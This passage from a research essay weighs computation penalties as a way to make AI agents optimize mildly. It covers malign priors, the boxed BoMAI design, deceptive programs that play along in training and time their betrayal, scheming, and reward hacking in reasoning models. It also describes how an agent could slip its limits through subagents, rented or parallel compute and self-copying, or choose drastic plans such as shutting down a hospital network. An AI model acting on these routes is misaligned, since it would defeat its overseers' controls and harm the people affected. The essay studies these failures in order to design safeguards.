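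Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) use a still simpler charge in *DLER*, a hard cap that gives no reward to any answer over a fixed length. At the start of training, nearly half the problems earned no reward on any of 16 attempts, which left the model little to learn from. After several changes to the training algorithm, answers became more than 70% shorter and the model recovered its original accuracy. The researchers conclude that earlier methods lost accuracy because of poor training, not the penalty. If so, the accuracy lost in any one experiment is a poor guide to how much a charge has to reduce accuracy.

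Agents that write software use far more tokens, because they read files and run commands over many turns. *Doing More with Less Tokens* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) charges such agents only on tasks where they succeed in more than 60% of attempts. It also ensures that a failed attempt never counts as good, however few tokens it used, and that a successful one never counts as bad. The table compares its results with those of the budget method, with the success rate and the average number of tokens per answer or task in each cell.

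| Model and task | Before training | Trained without a charge | Trained with a charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B, mathematics | 51.1%, 5,176 | 48.4%, 3,484 | 50.3%, 2,462 |
| DeepSeek-1.5B, mathematics | 46.7%, 9,940 | 44.5%, 4,892 | 44.6%, 2,914 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, software | 32.8%, 4.5 million | 37.4%, 6.8 million | 40.0%, 4.5 million |
| Qwen3.5-35B, software | 57.2%, 2.9 million | 59.2%, 5.2 million | 60.6%, 2.7 million |

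The size of the saving depends heavily on whether charged agents are compared with untrained agents or with agents trained without a charge. With the charge, the first model's answers became 52% shorter than before training but only 29% shorter than after training without a charge, probably because both kinds of training limited answers to 4,000 tokens. On software tasks, across three models and two sets of tasks, the charged agents used 40% fewer tokens than agents trained without a charge but only about 5% fewer than untrained agents, so the charge mostly prevented training from increasing token use.

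The rules that put success first were essential. Without them, the smallest software agent used only 2.1 million tokens per task, but its success rate fell to 29.2%, lower than before training.

The three methods tested on mathematics charge a useful step as much as a useless one of the same length. For software, Li and colleagues add a penalty for the fifth of turns with the most confident next-word predictions, because those turns are more often unproductive. Chen, Zhou and Hu (2026), in *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning*, tried to tell useful steps from useless ones in mathematics and science. A small classifier labels each part of an answer, and the training procedure lowers the penalty by up to 10% for parts that set out the reasoning and raises it by 10% for parts that repeat an earlier sentence word for word. Compared with an existing token penalty,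 this saved another 3.1% of tokens at the same accuracy of 62%. Such small adjustments could be expected to have a small effect, but the result still suggests that separating necessary reasoning from excess won't be easy.

The best evidence about excess comes from the software agents. Li and colleagues counted how often an agent repeated the same command or spent at least 15 turns in a row only searching and reading files. Both happened less often when the agent was charged for computation. This is a modest kind of mildness, since an agent that keeps rereading a project before a small repair is a little like one that keeps checking whether the car is pink.

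But the tests recorded only whether the repair worked and how many tokens it took, not whether the agent changed more of the project than it needed to. Token counts don't show this, because a drastic command can be as short as a cautious one. An experimenter could test this directly by offering the agent a drastic plan that slightly raises its chance of success, and counting how often it chooses that plan as the charge for computation rises.

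## Charging world-models and trained programs

A designer can also leave an agent's deliberation uncharged and instead charge the programs it might use as world-models or the programs that training might produce. Training adjusts a neural network's weights until the network scores well, which selects one of the programs that the network could compute. In both cases, several candidates usually fit the evidence equally well, and a charge on length, runtime or memory can decide between them.

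### Reasoners inside short programs

Solomonoff's prior weights programs by length alone, so a short program can run an entire universe without a penalty for runtime. In 2016, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that this makes the prior "malign", because some of the shortest programs that fit an agent's observations may contain intelligent beings who predict those observations to influence whoever relies on the predictions. Mark Xu sets out the argument at length in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*.

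Suppose the agent has to predict what a person will type next. A program could simulate the person and the room, or the whole universe from its beginning, and then pick out the typing. Simulating the universe may take less code, because its initial conditions are simpler than a room with a person in it, but locating one keyboard in it takes many bits. Another program could simulate a different, simpler universe whose inhabitants simulate ours, and read its prediction from a place those inhabitants control.

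Xu uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules, to estimate how short such a program could be. Programmers have written the game in 6 to 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu allows eight more bytes for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and two for a rule about which cell to read and when. With the 6-byte version, the total is about 16 bytes, or 128 bits, and Xu gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes.

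The inhabitants might work out that their universe is simple enough to carry weight in somebody's prior. They would then predict accurately for a long time, since a wrong prediction would eliminate their program, and change the output when someone was about to base an important decision on it. Xu argues that the program needs no extra length to specify this switch, because it contains only the universe's laws and starting pattern, and the inhabitants think of the plan themselves.

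They can also concentrate their efforts. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a reference machine that suits them, and that one decision in a thousand is important. By ignoring everything else, they could gain a factor of 10^9 to 10^12, which is worth 30 to 40 bits of program length.

An agent with such a world-model might predict its camera images perfectly for years and then become certain that its owner will reward it only for some action that the inhabitants want. A charge on deliberation wouldn't prevent this, because the agent could reach the wrong conclusion after very little thought.

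If many civilizations tried this with opposing aims, their influence might cancel out. Xu answers that weights fall exponentially with program length, so the simplest universe may dominate, and that a hundred equally simple ones could each act with a probability of 1%. A designer could also choose the reference machine using precise historical data, so that outsiders wouldn't know which machine to target. This works only if those data are hard to simulate from every other universe and the civilizations don't coordinate.

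### Does a runtime charge remove them?

The inhabitants have to evolve, learn physics and study other universes before they can predict anything, and a runtime charge penalizes all of this. Suppose the honest world-model runs for 10^20 steps and the universe with inhabitants runs for 10^40. Under the Kt-based prior, the extra runtime lowers the universe's weight by a factor of 10^20, or 66 bits. That equals about eight bytes of program, half of what Xu allows for the whole Game of Life universe. If the honest model is more than eight bytes longer, the universe still gets more weight. Charging ten bits per doubling of runtime would raise the margin to 83 bytes, but it would also make the agent doubt accurate models of physics that are slow to run.

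In 2019, Michael Cohen posted *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, a design for an agent whose prior penalizes world-models for the computation they use in each episode (a limited stretch of interaction). In the comments, Christiano and Wei Dai questioned whether this penalty would exclude the reasoners.

Cohen compared a program that runs a good prediction algorithm with one that simulates aliens who decide to run the same algorithm and later betray the user. The program with the aliens is slower because it does the same work and more. Cohen was 97% confident that running the algorithm inside a simulated world would at least double the runtime. But doubling the runtime adds only one bit under Kt, so the argument works only if runtime is charged more steeply than in Kt or the program with the aliens isn't shorter than the other.

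Dai answered that a program could encode an artificial agent directly, without the reasoner having to evolve, and include the slowest parts of the prediction algorithm as built-in routines. Christiano added that on some reference machines, the reasoner could write new code and hand control to it at full speed. Cohen replied that this was impossible in the design because each world-model was a separate Turing machine with fixed rules. Every built-in routine would also make the agent's program longer. Once all of them were built in, the program would be the honest algorithm plus extra code for the betrayal.

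Christiano's main argument was that a predictor that works out its shortcuts by reasoning can be a much shorter program than one that has them written in. Suppose the laws of physics take 1,000 bits to write down, while a fast approximation full of shortcuts takes 100,000. A program that spells out the approximation starts with a weight of at most 2^(-100,000). A reasoner can start from the laws and work out the shortcuts, so its program needs little more than 1,000 bits. Cohen pointed out that an honest program can do this too, and argued that "do science" is shorter than "do science, then betray". But then the best predictor is itself a reasoner that pursues a goal, and Christiano's worry was that such a reasoner might be malign. Christiano saw good arguments for safety only in the limit where the designer penalizes runtime and ignores length.

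Dai also noticed that the charge stayed the same across episodes while evidence kept accumulating, so the most accurate world-model would eventually win, however large the charge. Cohen replied that the charge only has to decide between equally accurate models, where it is weighed against length.

Choosing how steep to make the charge is still a problem. A very steep charge selects a world-model that outputs random bits, which is useless but harmless. Cohen suggested starting with a very steep charge and relaxing it slowly. Dai objected that nobody knows how wide the safe range is, or whether the agent would become useful within it.

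Jessica Taylor, in *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, doubts that a speed prior would help, because a program may not need to simulate the aliens. It could reason abstractly about the chance that aliens have built a copy of Earth and control what happens there next, and a program that reasons this way can be both short and fast. A commenter on the post asks how the program could know what the aliens would output without simulating them. One answer, from a review posted under Xu's essay, is that a capable reasoner could estimate the typical aims of such civilizations without predicting any one of them in detail. The reviewer concludes that speed priors are vulnerable as well.

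Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, pointed out that a fast program can contain slower ones. Suppose a program has to classify 1,000 images and starts by searching for a classifier. After a million steps of search, it can find one that takes 10,000 steps per image. After a billion, it can find one that takes 100. The total is 11 million steps with the slow classifier and about a billion with the fast one, so a charge on total runtime favors the slow classifier. The inner search may also favor short programs, which would bring back the reasoners that the runtime charge was meant to remove.

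A 2024 objection is to the malign-prior argument itself. Solomonoff's prior is uncomputable, so nobody inside a program can run it or simulate someone who does. A program's inhabitants could only study a computable substitute. People who need answers in a reasonable time would choose a substitute that favors fast programs, and it would give little weight to a universe that has to evolve its inhabitants first. If the substitute did include the inhabitants' universe, simulating its user would require them to simulate themselves. The simulation would run slower than their own world, so they would already have produced their output by the time it showed somebody reading it.

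To steer a predictor from inside, a reasoner therefore needs a way to foresee what the predictor will do that takes less computation than running it. One reply is that such shortcuts are common. For example, an expert who is one of ten advising a government can guess what will win officials' trust without reproducing the whole government. On this view, a perfectly efficient predictor would still be safe, since nothing inside it could predict its behavior with less computation. But no practical predictor is likely to be that efficient, so a designer can't rule out shortcuts, although neither side has produced a concrete one.

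Christiano's remark about charging only for runtime suggests a much harsher remedy, which is to let a neural network use each weight at most once. Taylor reports Christiano's view that such networks are probably benign. Each step of computation then needs its own parameter, so a program that runs for a trillion steps must be a trillion parameters long. Such a network can't simulate a universe from a short description, but it also can't reuse a simple rule, and that reuse is much of what makes short programs useful.

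### BoMAI: a sealed room and a charge on memory

BoMAI, short for "boxed myopic artificial intelligence", is the most fully worked-out example of an agent with a charge on its world-models. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes the agent, and *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) refines its prior.

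BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. Opening the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps earn nothing. BoMAI chooses its actions to maximize reward in the current episode only. It therefore gains nothing from seizing power outside the room, because its text can affect the outside world only after the episode has ended.

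At the start of each episode, BoMAI picks its most probable world-model and plans optimally within it, with no charge for planning. In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions instead. The probability that the mentor takes over is proportional to how much BoMAI expects to learn from it, up to a maximum of 1. Cohen and colleagues prove that this probability goes to zero and that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. The proof requires the true world-model to be among BoMAI's candidates, so BoMAI has to consider an enormous number of programs, and Cohen and colleagues call it "not remotely tractable".

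Even in the room, BoMAI may learn a wrong model of its reward. One world-model might treat the reward as the number the operator types, and another as whatever number the computer's memory holds, even if somebody changes it later. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both models fit the data perfectly. But an agent acting on the second model might persuade the operator to leave and start something outside that eventually overwrites the memory. Since the data can't distinguish the two models, the prior has to favor the harmless one.

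The prior does this by limiting the memory that a world-model can use during an episode. Each world-model is a Turing machine that alternates between two phases:

- During an episode, it reads BoMAI's actions and outputs observations and rewards. It has a work tape of only ℓ cells.
- Between episodes, it has an unlimited work tape but can't output anything.

In the 2019 paper, the weight of a world-model is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. (This β is the factor by which each cell reduces the weight, not the number of bits charged per doubling of runtime.) The 2021 paper also counts the machine's internal states. If there are S of them, then

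Space = ℓ + log S

and the weight is proportional to

β^Space / (S² × N_S)

where N_S is the number of machines with S states. Doubling the number of states has the same effect on Space as adding a cell. Dividing by N_S makes machines with many states less probable, so it does roughly what a length charge does.

One hundred extra cells divide the weight by 2^100 when β is ½ and by 10^200 when β is 0.01. A long runtime adds very little to the charge, since a machine can count to 10^20 with about 67 cells.

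Cohen and colleagues charge for memory because an honest world-model needn't simulate the outside world during an episode. Nothing outside can affect the room while the door is shut, so the model can compute what happened outside after the episode ends, using the unlimited tape. A model in which the rewards depend on the outside effects of BoMAI's actions has to track those effects before it outputs the rewards. That should take extra cells but not necessarily extra time, because a program can often save time by storing more. In notes on the original post, Cohen calls the new prior "much better" than the earlier one and says it made two of the earlier assumptions obsolete.

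The Space Requirements Assumption replaced them. Cohen and colleagues call a world-model benign if the rewards it predicts don't depend on outside events that BoMAI's actions in that episode could cause. The assumption is that any non-benign world-model that predicts almost perfectly from some point on uses more space than a perfectly accurate one.

Given this assumption, they prove that as β approaches zero, the probability that BoMAI's world-model is benign in every episode after some point approaches one. The argument has three parts:

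1. BoMAI's chosen world-model eventually predicts almost perfectly, for the actions that BoMAI actually takes.
2. If β is small enough, the chosen model eventually uses no more space than the true one. For example, if the prior odds of the true model against all larger models combined are 100 to 1, the chance that BoMAI keeps returning to larger models is below 1%.
3. By the assumption, an accurate model that isn't benign uses more space than the true one, so BoMAI eventually stops choosing such models.

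The theorem doesn't specify how small β must be or how many episodes BoMAI needs, so the designer can't tell when the agent has become safe. The prior also doesn't penalize memory use between episodes, so a world-model could use that memory to simulate a universe in which reasoners evolve and leave a compact rule for the next episode. The proof excludes this only by assuming that every such rule takes more space than a faithful model of the room.

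To test the assumption, Cohen and colleagues surveyed a public leaderboard of agents for simple control tasks, OpenAI Gym, in September 2019. For each task they considered the neural-network agents that scored above the median and picked the one that used the least memory. They measured memory by the width of the network's widest layer, and the size of the environment by how many numbers describe its state. This gave ten data points:

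| Task | Numbers in the state | Width of the widest layer |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 2 | 20 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 8 |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 24 |
| Acrobot | 6 | 64 |
| Lunar lander | 8 | 64 |
| Lunar lander, continuous controls | 8 | 128 |
| Two-legged walker (Walker2d) | 11 | 64 |
| Four-legged "ant" | 11 | 110 |
| Two-legged walker (BipedalWalker) | 24 | 400 |
| The same on hard terrain | 24 | 1,600 |

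Memory generally rises with the size of the environment, though it differs by a factor of four between two tasks with equally large states. Cohen and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. It is also only loosely related to the assumption, because these networks choose actions and needn't predict the world, and their programmers may have made them wider than necessary. As Cohen and colleagues suggest, a closer test would compare an environment with a larger one that contains it.

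Even if the theorem applies, BoMAI isn't a mild optimizer, because the charge on world-models limits where it optimizes but not how hard. Asked for a plan to paint a car pink, it would have no reason to post guards around the car, but it would try as hard as it could to get a high reward from the operator before the door opened. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it has an incentive to be convincing rather than correct. They consider this tolerable because the operators can discover such a failure and correct for it.

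### Programs that play along in training

A trained network can also behave well for the wrong reason. It may have a goal its designers didn't intend, realize that they would change that goal if they knew about it, and do what they want until it can act freely. Such a network needs more computation than one whose goal is just to do the task, so a runtime charge might make training less likely to select it.

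Paul Colognese develops this argument in his 2022 post *Deception?! I ain’t got time for that!* and shows that it matters which runtime the designer charges for. Suppose training consists of 99 easy tasks that take 1,000 steps each and one hard task that takes 10,000. A deceptive program solves them in the same way but takes 500 extra steps on each easy task to plan and check whether it is still in training.

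| | Honest program | Deceptive program |
|---|---|---|
| Longest runtime on any task | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Average runtime | 1,090 | 1,585 |

A charge on the longest runtime is the same for both programs, because the deceptive one does its scheming when the work is light. A charge on the average runtime penalizes the deceptive program for taking 45% more steps. If the charge is on the logarithm of the average, however, the difference is only 0.54 bits, so the deceptive program has the lower total charge if it is even one bit shorter.

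Colognese defines misbehavior as computation that doesn't help performance, so removing it from a program always saves steps. But the argument also depends on training being able to reach the honest version. If the fastest way to solve a task is to search for another program, and that search tends to find deceptive ones, then the fastest program that performs well may itself be deceptive.

The unsigned post *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, also from 2022, considers length as well. It compares an honest program with two deceptive ones:

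- The honest program stores a goal close to the one the designers want and pursues it at once.
- The "fast" deceptive program stores the same goal and a test for whether it has left training. For instance, it might look for the factors of a particular 2,048-bit number, which training is unlikely to contain. When the test succeeds, it switches to another goal.
- The "simple" deceptive program stores only a very simple goal of its own. In each episode, it works out that it should play along and what the designers want.

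The fast deceptive program is longer and slower than the honest one, so any penalty on length and runtime favors the honest one. The simple deceptive program is shorter but slower than the honest one, so which of them the penalty favors depends on how much weight it gives length relative to runtime.

Suppose it takes 20 bits to store the designers' goal, and the honest program runs for 2^10 steps. The simple deceptive program finds the goal by trying all 2^20 possibilities, at one step each, and then does the same work. Leaving out the parts that both programs share, the charges are:

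| Charge | Honest program | Simple deceptive program | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2\|p\| + log t (Schmidhuber's prior) | 50 | 20 | Deceptive |
| \|p\| + log t (Kt) | 30 | 20 | Deceptive |
| \|p\| + 3 log t | 50 | 60 | Honest |
| \|p\| + 10^-4 × t | 20.1 | 105 | Honest |

Both standard formulas favor deception here. The honest program scores better only if the designer charges more than two bits per doubling of runtime, or a high enough amount per step.

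*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* argues that storing a fact should usually add less to the charge than working it out again, because any search must consider several candidates. But a capable program wouldn't try a million candidates. If it could infer the designers' goal in 100 extra steps, it would have the lower charge in all four rows. However, an honest program that already understands what people want may need far fewer than 20 bits to point to that concept.

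The post's claim also covers only the programs that training favors in the end. A network might pick up a bad goal early, before it can detect that it is in training, and then protect that goal by behaving as training rewards. A charge that would have favored an honest network from the start may not undo this.

### Putting the charge into training

Ordinary training does not explicitly charge for runtime. A standard network passes every input through the same number of layers, so it uses the same number of steps whether or not some of them are used for scheming. The only natural pressure for speed comes from the developer's budget, since running the network for twice as long per episode leaves time for half as many episodes.

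*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* proposes charging for runtime by letting the network run several times on each input, with its earlier output as notes. The developer trains the network with a few runs and allows more only if it can't do the task. This limits only the longest runtime, so a deceptive program could still scheme on easy tasks. To limit the average runtime, Colognese suggests predicting how many runs each task needs, or attaching an output to each of several layers and rewarding early answers. But an already deceptive network could deliberately give poor early answers to get more time.

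Memory weakens all of these methods. A program that can store notes between episodes has to work out its plan only once, so its average runtime keeps falling, as it does for a policy that searches only in its first trial. Both 2022 posts warn about this.

Hubinger also doubted that developers would accept a strong speed charge, because it could make networks generalize badly. As networks get larger, their errors on new data tend to fall, then rise to a peak near the size at which they can just fit all their training data, then fall again. If a developer uses size as a stand-in for runtime and picks the smallest network that fits the data, that network will be close to the peak. The objection is weaker against a charge on the steps that a large network uses, although the fastest program may still be a table of memorized answers. Colognese proposes testing for generalization during training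 and rejecting programs that fail.

Developers now use token charges when training language models. These are explicit charges on runtime, but some of them let a model scheme without penalty. Under the budget method of Liu, Zhao and colleagues, with a budget of 2,000 tokens and λ at 1, spending 20 tokens on deceptive reasoning lowers the reward by 0.01 if the answer is already over budget. If the answer stays under budget, those tokens carry no penalty. Colognese found the same weakness in a charge on the longest runtime. Liu, Zhao and colleagues measured accuracy and answer length, so their experiment can't show whether the charge made deception less likely. A token charge also doesn't cover reasoning that the network does between tokens.

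### A tenth of a percent of the computation

Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) tries to estimate how much scheming would cost. A "schemer" is a model that plays along in training in order to gain power later. Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of extra reasoning it might do:

- It has to decide that doing well in training serves its goal.
- It has to check whether the time has come to escape or take over.
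- It may also sabotage its developers' work in the meantime, without getting caught.

Deciding to play along may take very little thought, and the model might store that decision instead of working it out each time. Checking whether a chance to escape is real is harder, especially if the developers keep setting traps that look like one. Sabotage is optional and probably takes the most thought, because the model has to cover its tracks. Developers can therefore make scheming take more computation by making their tests harder to detect, as Colognese also notes.

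For a rough calculation, Carlsmith imagines a network with 1,000 layers and fewer than 10,000 sequential steps per input. If a scheming model takes ten steps to decide to play along with training, the decision uses at least 0.1% of its computation. In return, the model can have a simpler goal. Carlsmith assumes that representing a concept such as honesty takes at most 0.0001% of the parameters of a trillion-parameter model. The share of computation lost is at least 1,000 times the share of parameters saved, so Carlsmith thinks that the burden of the extra reasoning probably outweighs the benefit of the simpler goal.

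A literal Kt charge gives the opposite answer. Increasing the runtime by 0.1% adds 0.0014 bits, while leaving out a millionth of a trillion parameters (a million parameters, at 16 bits each) saves 16 million bits. To reverse this, a linear charge on ten steps would have to be 1.6 million bits per step. Carlsmith's comparison treats one percent of the computation as roughly as important as one percent of the parameters, while Kt compares absolute numbers of bits with ratios of runtimes. Neither is obviously the right description of training, since the network has a fixed number of parameters and layers. Wasted steps or parameters matter in training mainly because the network could have used them to earn more reward.

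Carlsmith warns that the calculation may not apply to models that can scheme in parallel with their other work or remember earlier conclusions. Both differences are also small enough that ordinary choices, such as when to stop training or how much room to give the model for notes, could matter more. Training that isn't sensitive to 0.1% of the computation won't reliably remove a schemer that wastes only that much.

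## How an agent can avoid the penalty, and whether low cost means mild behaviour

Wherever a designer applies the charge, an agent may avoid it by doing its computing where nobody counts it, or may carry out a drastic plan that takes very little computation. A designer should test a proposed penalty for both failures.

### Computation outside the meter

In 2015, the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong described the basic loophole in *The subagent problem is really hard*. Suppose the designer tells an agent to achieve a goal within a fixed number of computer cycles. The agent can use those cycles to build a second agent with the same goal and no limit. Even if the first agent shuts down as instructed, the second keeps pursuing the goal.

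Suppose a 200-bit program takes 1,000 steps to rent outside computers and start an optimizer on them. Its Kt-cost is 200 + 10 = 210 bits, even if the optimizer then runs for 10^20 steps. An agent that does the same task itself, with a sensible 2,000-bit procedure that runs for 2^30 steps, has a Kt-cost of 2,000 + 30 = 2,030 bits.

Counting the optimizer's steps would fix a linear charge. At 10^-9 per step, the charge for the agent that delegates would rise from a millionth to 10^11. But Kt would rise only from 210 bits to 266, because its runtime term would grow from 10 bits to 66, and delegating would still carry a much lower charge than doing the work.

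Agents have other ways around the meter, and the formulas differ in which ones they cover:

| What the agent does | Length charge | Runtime charge | Kt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds a second agent | Counts new code, but not code copied from free inputs | Counts the building, not what the second agent does later | Same gaps as both |
| Uses outside computers | Counts the request | Counts the wait, if the clock keeps running | Counts the request and the logarithm of any wait |
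| Calls a free library | Counts only the call | Counts the library's steps, if they run on the metered machine | Counts the call and the logarithm of those steps |
| Looks up a result in its free inputs | Counts only the lookup code | Counts only the lookup | Adds a few bits |
| Stores results in its own program | Counts every stored bit | Counts only the lookup | Counts every stored bit |

An agent can also avoid much of the penalty by computing in parallel if the charge counts only sequential steps, and not how many processors are working at once. For example, an agent with enough processors could evaluate 2^40 plans at the same time, using 1,000 steps for each, and then find the best one by comparing them in pairs, which takes 40 more rounds. It would be charged for about 1,040 steps, although its processors would have carried out about 10^15.

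Cryptographers ran into a similar problem when they defined security. They call a cipher secure if no attack program can break it within a given running time. Bernstein and Lange (2013) recount in *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete* that an influential paper at first counted only the running time. An attack program could then contain a sorted table of all 2^128 keys and their outputs, and find the right key almost at once. A later version added the program's length to its running time, which is the |p| + t charge. Under this charge, the table makes the program so long that the attack exceeds any realistic limit.

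Bernstein and Lange argue that the repair was not enough. Several standard systems almost certainly have attack programs whose length and running time add up to far less than 2^128. Nobody can use these programs, because finding them would take longer than breaking the systems in the ordinary way, but the definition doesn't count the work of finding them. For example, if an attack relies on a well-chosen 60-bit string, the string adds only 60 to the sum, even though finding it may have taken 2^60 tries.

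Kt does better here because 60 extra bits of program add as much to the penalty as a 2^60-fold increase in runtime. But if the designer treats a table or a network's trained weights as free input, neither formula includes the work that went into producing them.

A designer could account for parallel hardware by using another measure that Bernstein and Lange recommend, the area of a chip multiplied by the time it runs. A thousand chips running for a second would then count the same as one chip running for a thousand seconds.

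Language models seem to have found a small loophole of this kind. Hybrid reasoning models can write out their thinking before answering or answer at once, and some training methods give correct answers a higher reward when the model skips the thinking. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (2026) addresses the resulting reward hacking by limiting the length of answers that supposedly involve no thinking, which suggests that the models had moved their reasoning into the answer. It sets a separate limit for each problem, based on the length of the solution the model writes after thinking, whereas earlier methods used one limit for all problems.

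Some ways of avoiding the penalty take so much computation that the penalty itself discourages them. *On Regularised Utility Functions* (2019) describes a hypothetical agent that moves to hardware whose activity doesn't fit the designer's definition of computation. The agent would first have to invent that hardware, and the penalty would apply to all the computation needed to do so.

The same reasoning applies to an agent that copies itself. Suppose it has ten billion weights and copying each one to an unmetered machine takes one step. At 10^-9 per step, the copying adds 10 to the charge, which is too much for a task worth 1. If each task takes a million steps, the agent would have to do more than 10,000 tasks before the copy reduced its total charge. This is a good reason to give agents small, short-lived goals, as *On Regularised Utility Functions* also recommends. Under Kt, however, the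 copying adds only about 33 bits. And if the agent can rent an existing optimizer, neither charge is much of an obstacle.

### Who is responsible for a successor's thinking?

Alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky sets a stricter requirement in his Arbital entry on mild optimization. Building a second system that optimizes hard must not count as a mild solution, even if building it takes the first system little effort. He compares this to a very capable person who gets lazy and builds an AI to do the job. Building an equally mild successor could be acceptable. A satisficer fails the requirement because it could reach its threshold by replacing itself with a maximizer.

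A designer who charges an agent for computation has to say which later computation belongs to the agent. Armstrong considers it almost impossible to define a subagent. It might be a corporation, an employee, or a thousand pieces of code on different computers that occasionally exchange messages. A pile of rocks with water running through it could be a work of art or a slow computer.

An imperfect definition also gives the agent a reason to build something that falls just outside it. *Tackling the subagent problem* gives the example of a rule requiring the agent to have little influence on the world if it stops running. The agent could satisfy this rule by building powerful subagents that undo their own work if anyone destroys the agent.

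The designer could try to charge the agent for all the thinking it causes, but that would include human thinking. *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* points out that it is hard to write a charge that covers an agent's delegates and successors without also covering all future human thought. If a medical agent saves a patient, that patient may go on thinking for another 40 years. An agent charged for that thinking would have a reason not to save the patient.

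Taylor et al. describe the same difficulty with penalties on side effects. An agent that must build a house for a homeless family while changing the world as little as possible may do best by building the house and keeping the family out.

A charge on elapsed time avoids some of these problems. The clock runs at the same speed whether the agent, a successor or a rented computer does the work, and human thinking doesn't make it run faster. But an agent can reduce this charge by using a million computers at once, and the charge doesn't cover a successor that keeps working after the task is finished.

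Another approach is to make the agent pass its penalty on to any successor it builds. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* calls this "forwarding" and treats it as the central difficulty of using speed charges to prevent deception. An agent that minimizes its own runtime has a reason to choose the successor that is quickest to build, however long that successor then runs, just as the fastest search for an image classifier can return a slow one. A designer could require every successor to carry the same charge, but would again have to define what counts as a successor.

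### A flawed penalty can partly protect itself

Kinniment accepts that any charge will probably have loopholes, but argues that a flawed one may still help. Suppose the agent could escape the charge by delegating its computation. Until it does, each further plan it considers adds to the charge, so it takes the first plan that is good enough. If many plans are good enough and only a few involve escaping, the agent will probably choose one that doesn't, even though escaping would score higher.

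An ordinary penalty on side effects has no such protection, whereas a computation penalty makes the search for its own flaws costly.

As with the ticket machine, the protection depends on the order in which the agent thinks of plans. An agent that has learned to write software by calling other programs may think of delegating first and avoid the penalty immediately.

Kinniment also warns that a single complete escape ends the restraint. Once thinking is free, the agent goes back to maximizing, and nothing in the penalty brings it back. If the chance of escape at each step is p, and the steps are independent, the chance that the agent has escaped within n steps is

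1 − (1 − p)^n

| Chance of escape per step | Within 100 steps | Within 1,000 steps | Within a million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 99.996% | practically certain |
| 0.1% | about 10% | 63% | practically certain |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 1% | 99.995% |

If the chance per step is constant and above zero, the total chance approaches 1 as the number of steps grows. To keep the total below 1% over a million steps, the designer would need a chance per step of about one in 100 million. The restraint is therefore much more useful for an agent that does a short task and stops than for one that runs for years. In practice, the steps may not be independent. An agent that faces the same decision a thousand times may make the same choice every time, so most of the risk would come from new situations.

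An agent that avoids part of the charge searches harder in later steps, which makes it more likely to find the next flaw. In the ticket machine model of planning, an agent examines 1/√(2c) plans on average, where c is the charge per plan, so avoiding 99% of the charge lets it examine ten times as many. If that raises its chance of escaping the charge completely from 0.1% to 1% per step, its chance of doing so within the next 100 steps rises from about 10% to 63%. Kinniment expects that this feedback could produce sudden changes in behaviour that are hard to predict.

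### Short, fast and drastic

Even if the meter counts every step, including those of any successor, the agent may do great damage with very little computation.

Imagine an agent that has to stop one computer in a hospital from sending spam. It has two plans, and both will certainly stop the spam:

- The drastic plan shuts down the hospital's whole network with one command. The program is 400 bits long and takes 2^10 steps.
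- The careful plan finds the program responsible, checks what else depends on it, stops it, and confirms that everything else still works. This takes 5,000 bits and 2^25 steps.

| Charge | Drastic plan | Careful plan |
|---|---|---|
| \|p\| (length only, as in K) | 400 | 5,000 |
| \|p\| + log t (Kt) | 410 | 5,025 |
| 2\|p\| + log t (Schmidhuber's speed prior) | 810 | 10,025 |

All three formulas favor the drastic plan, as would any other that rises with length and runtime. Changing how much length counts relative to runtime can't help, because the drastic program is both shorter and faster. Raising λ only strengthens the preference for the drastic plan. Schmidhuber's speed prior would give the drastic program 2^9,215 times as much weight as the other.

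The task's utility can outweigh the penalty. At a λ of 0.0001 per bit, the careful plan's Kt penalty is about 0.46 higher, so the agent will choose that plan if the designer has set the utility to drop by more than 0.46 when the network fails. But the designer has to foresee the damage, and the penalty makes the agent less careful about everything the designer left out.

Drastic plans can be short because exceptions make a program longer. A program that turns off everything doesn't need a list of what to leave running. Picking out one of 1,000 computers takes about ten bits, and describing which services the patients rely on takes many more. A built-in instruction for stopping one program safely would shorten the careful plan, but somebody has to write such an instruction for every kind of task.

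A plan's effects can also grow while its program stays the same length. A short program that copies itself onto new machines, doubling the number of copies each round, makes about a trillion copies in 40 rounds. A linear penalty on the steps run by every copy would heavily penalize this plan, but a logarithmic one would add only about 40 bits. Arbital warns that a mild optimizer might find a solution that takes hardly any effort and still turns whole galaxies into pink cars.

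A plan can also use an enormous amount of computation and be harmless. The search for three cubes that sum to 42 took roughly 10^19 processor cycles, and its main side effect was the cost of the electricity.

This is why Arbital calls for an agent that optimizes mildly, has a low impact and pursues a small goal that it can clearly achieve. A computation penalty can at best make the agent optimize mildly. The designer still needs a separate penalty for side effects, and the problem of the house and the homeless family shows that nobody has a fully satisfactory one.

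Taylor et al. suggest testing mild agents in video games with deliberate bugs that a particularly clever sequence of moves can exploit. A mild agent should get a high score without using the bugs. A computation penalty should help if finding a bug takes a long search. If the exploit is short and easy to find, the penalty makes it more attractive, because using it takes less computation than playing the game.

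### Limiting departures from a baseline

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015) describes Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, which limits how far an agent's choices can depart from a baseline, such as the actions a human would be likely to take. A 0.1-quantilizer ranks the possible actions by expected utility, keeps the highest-ranked ones that together make up 10% of the baseline probability, and picks one of them at random in proportion to its baseline probability.

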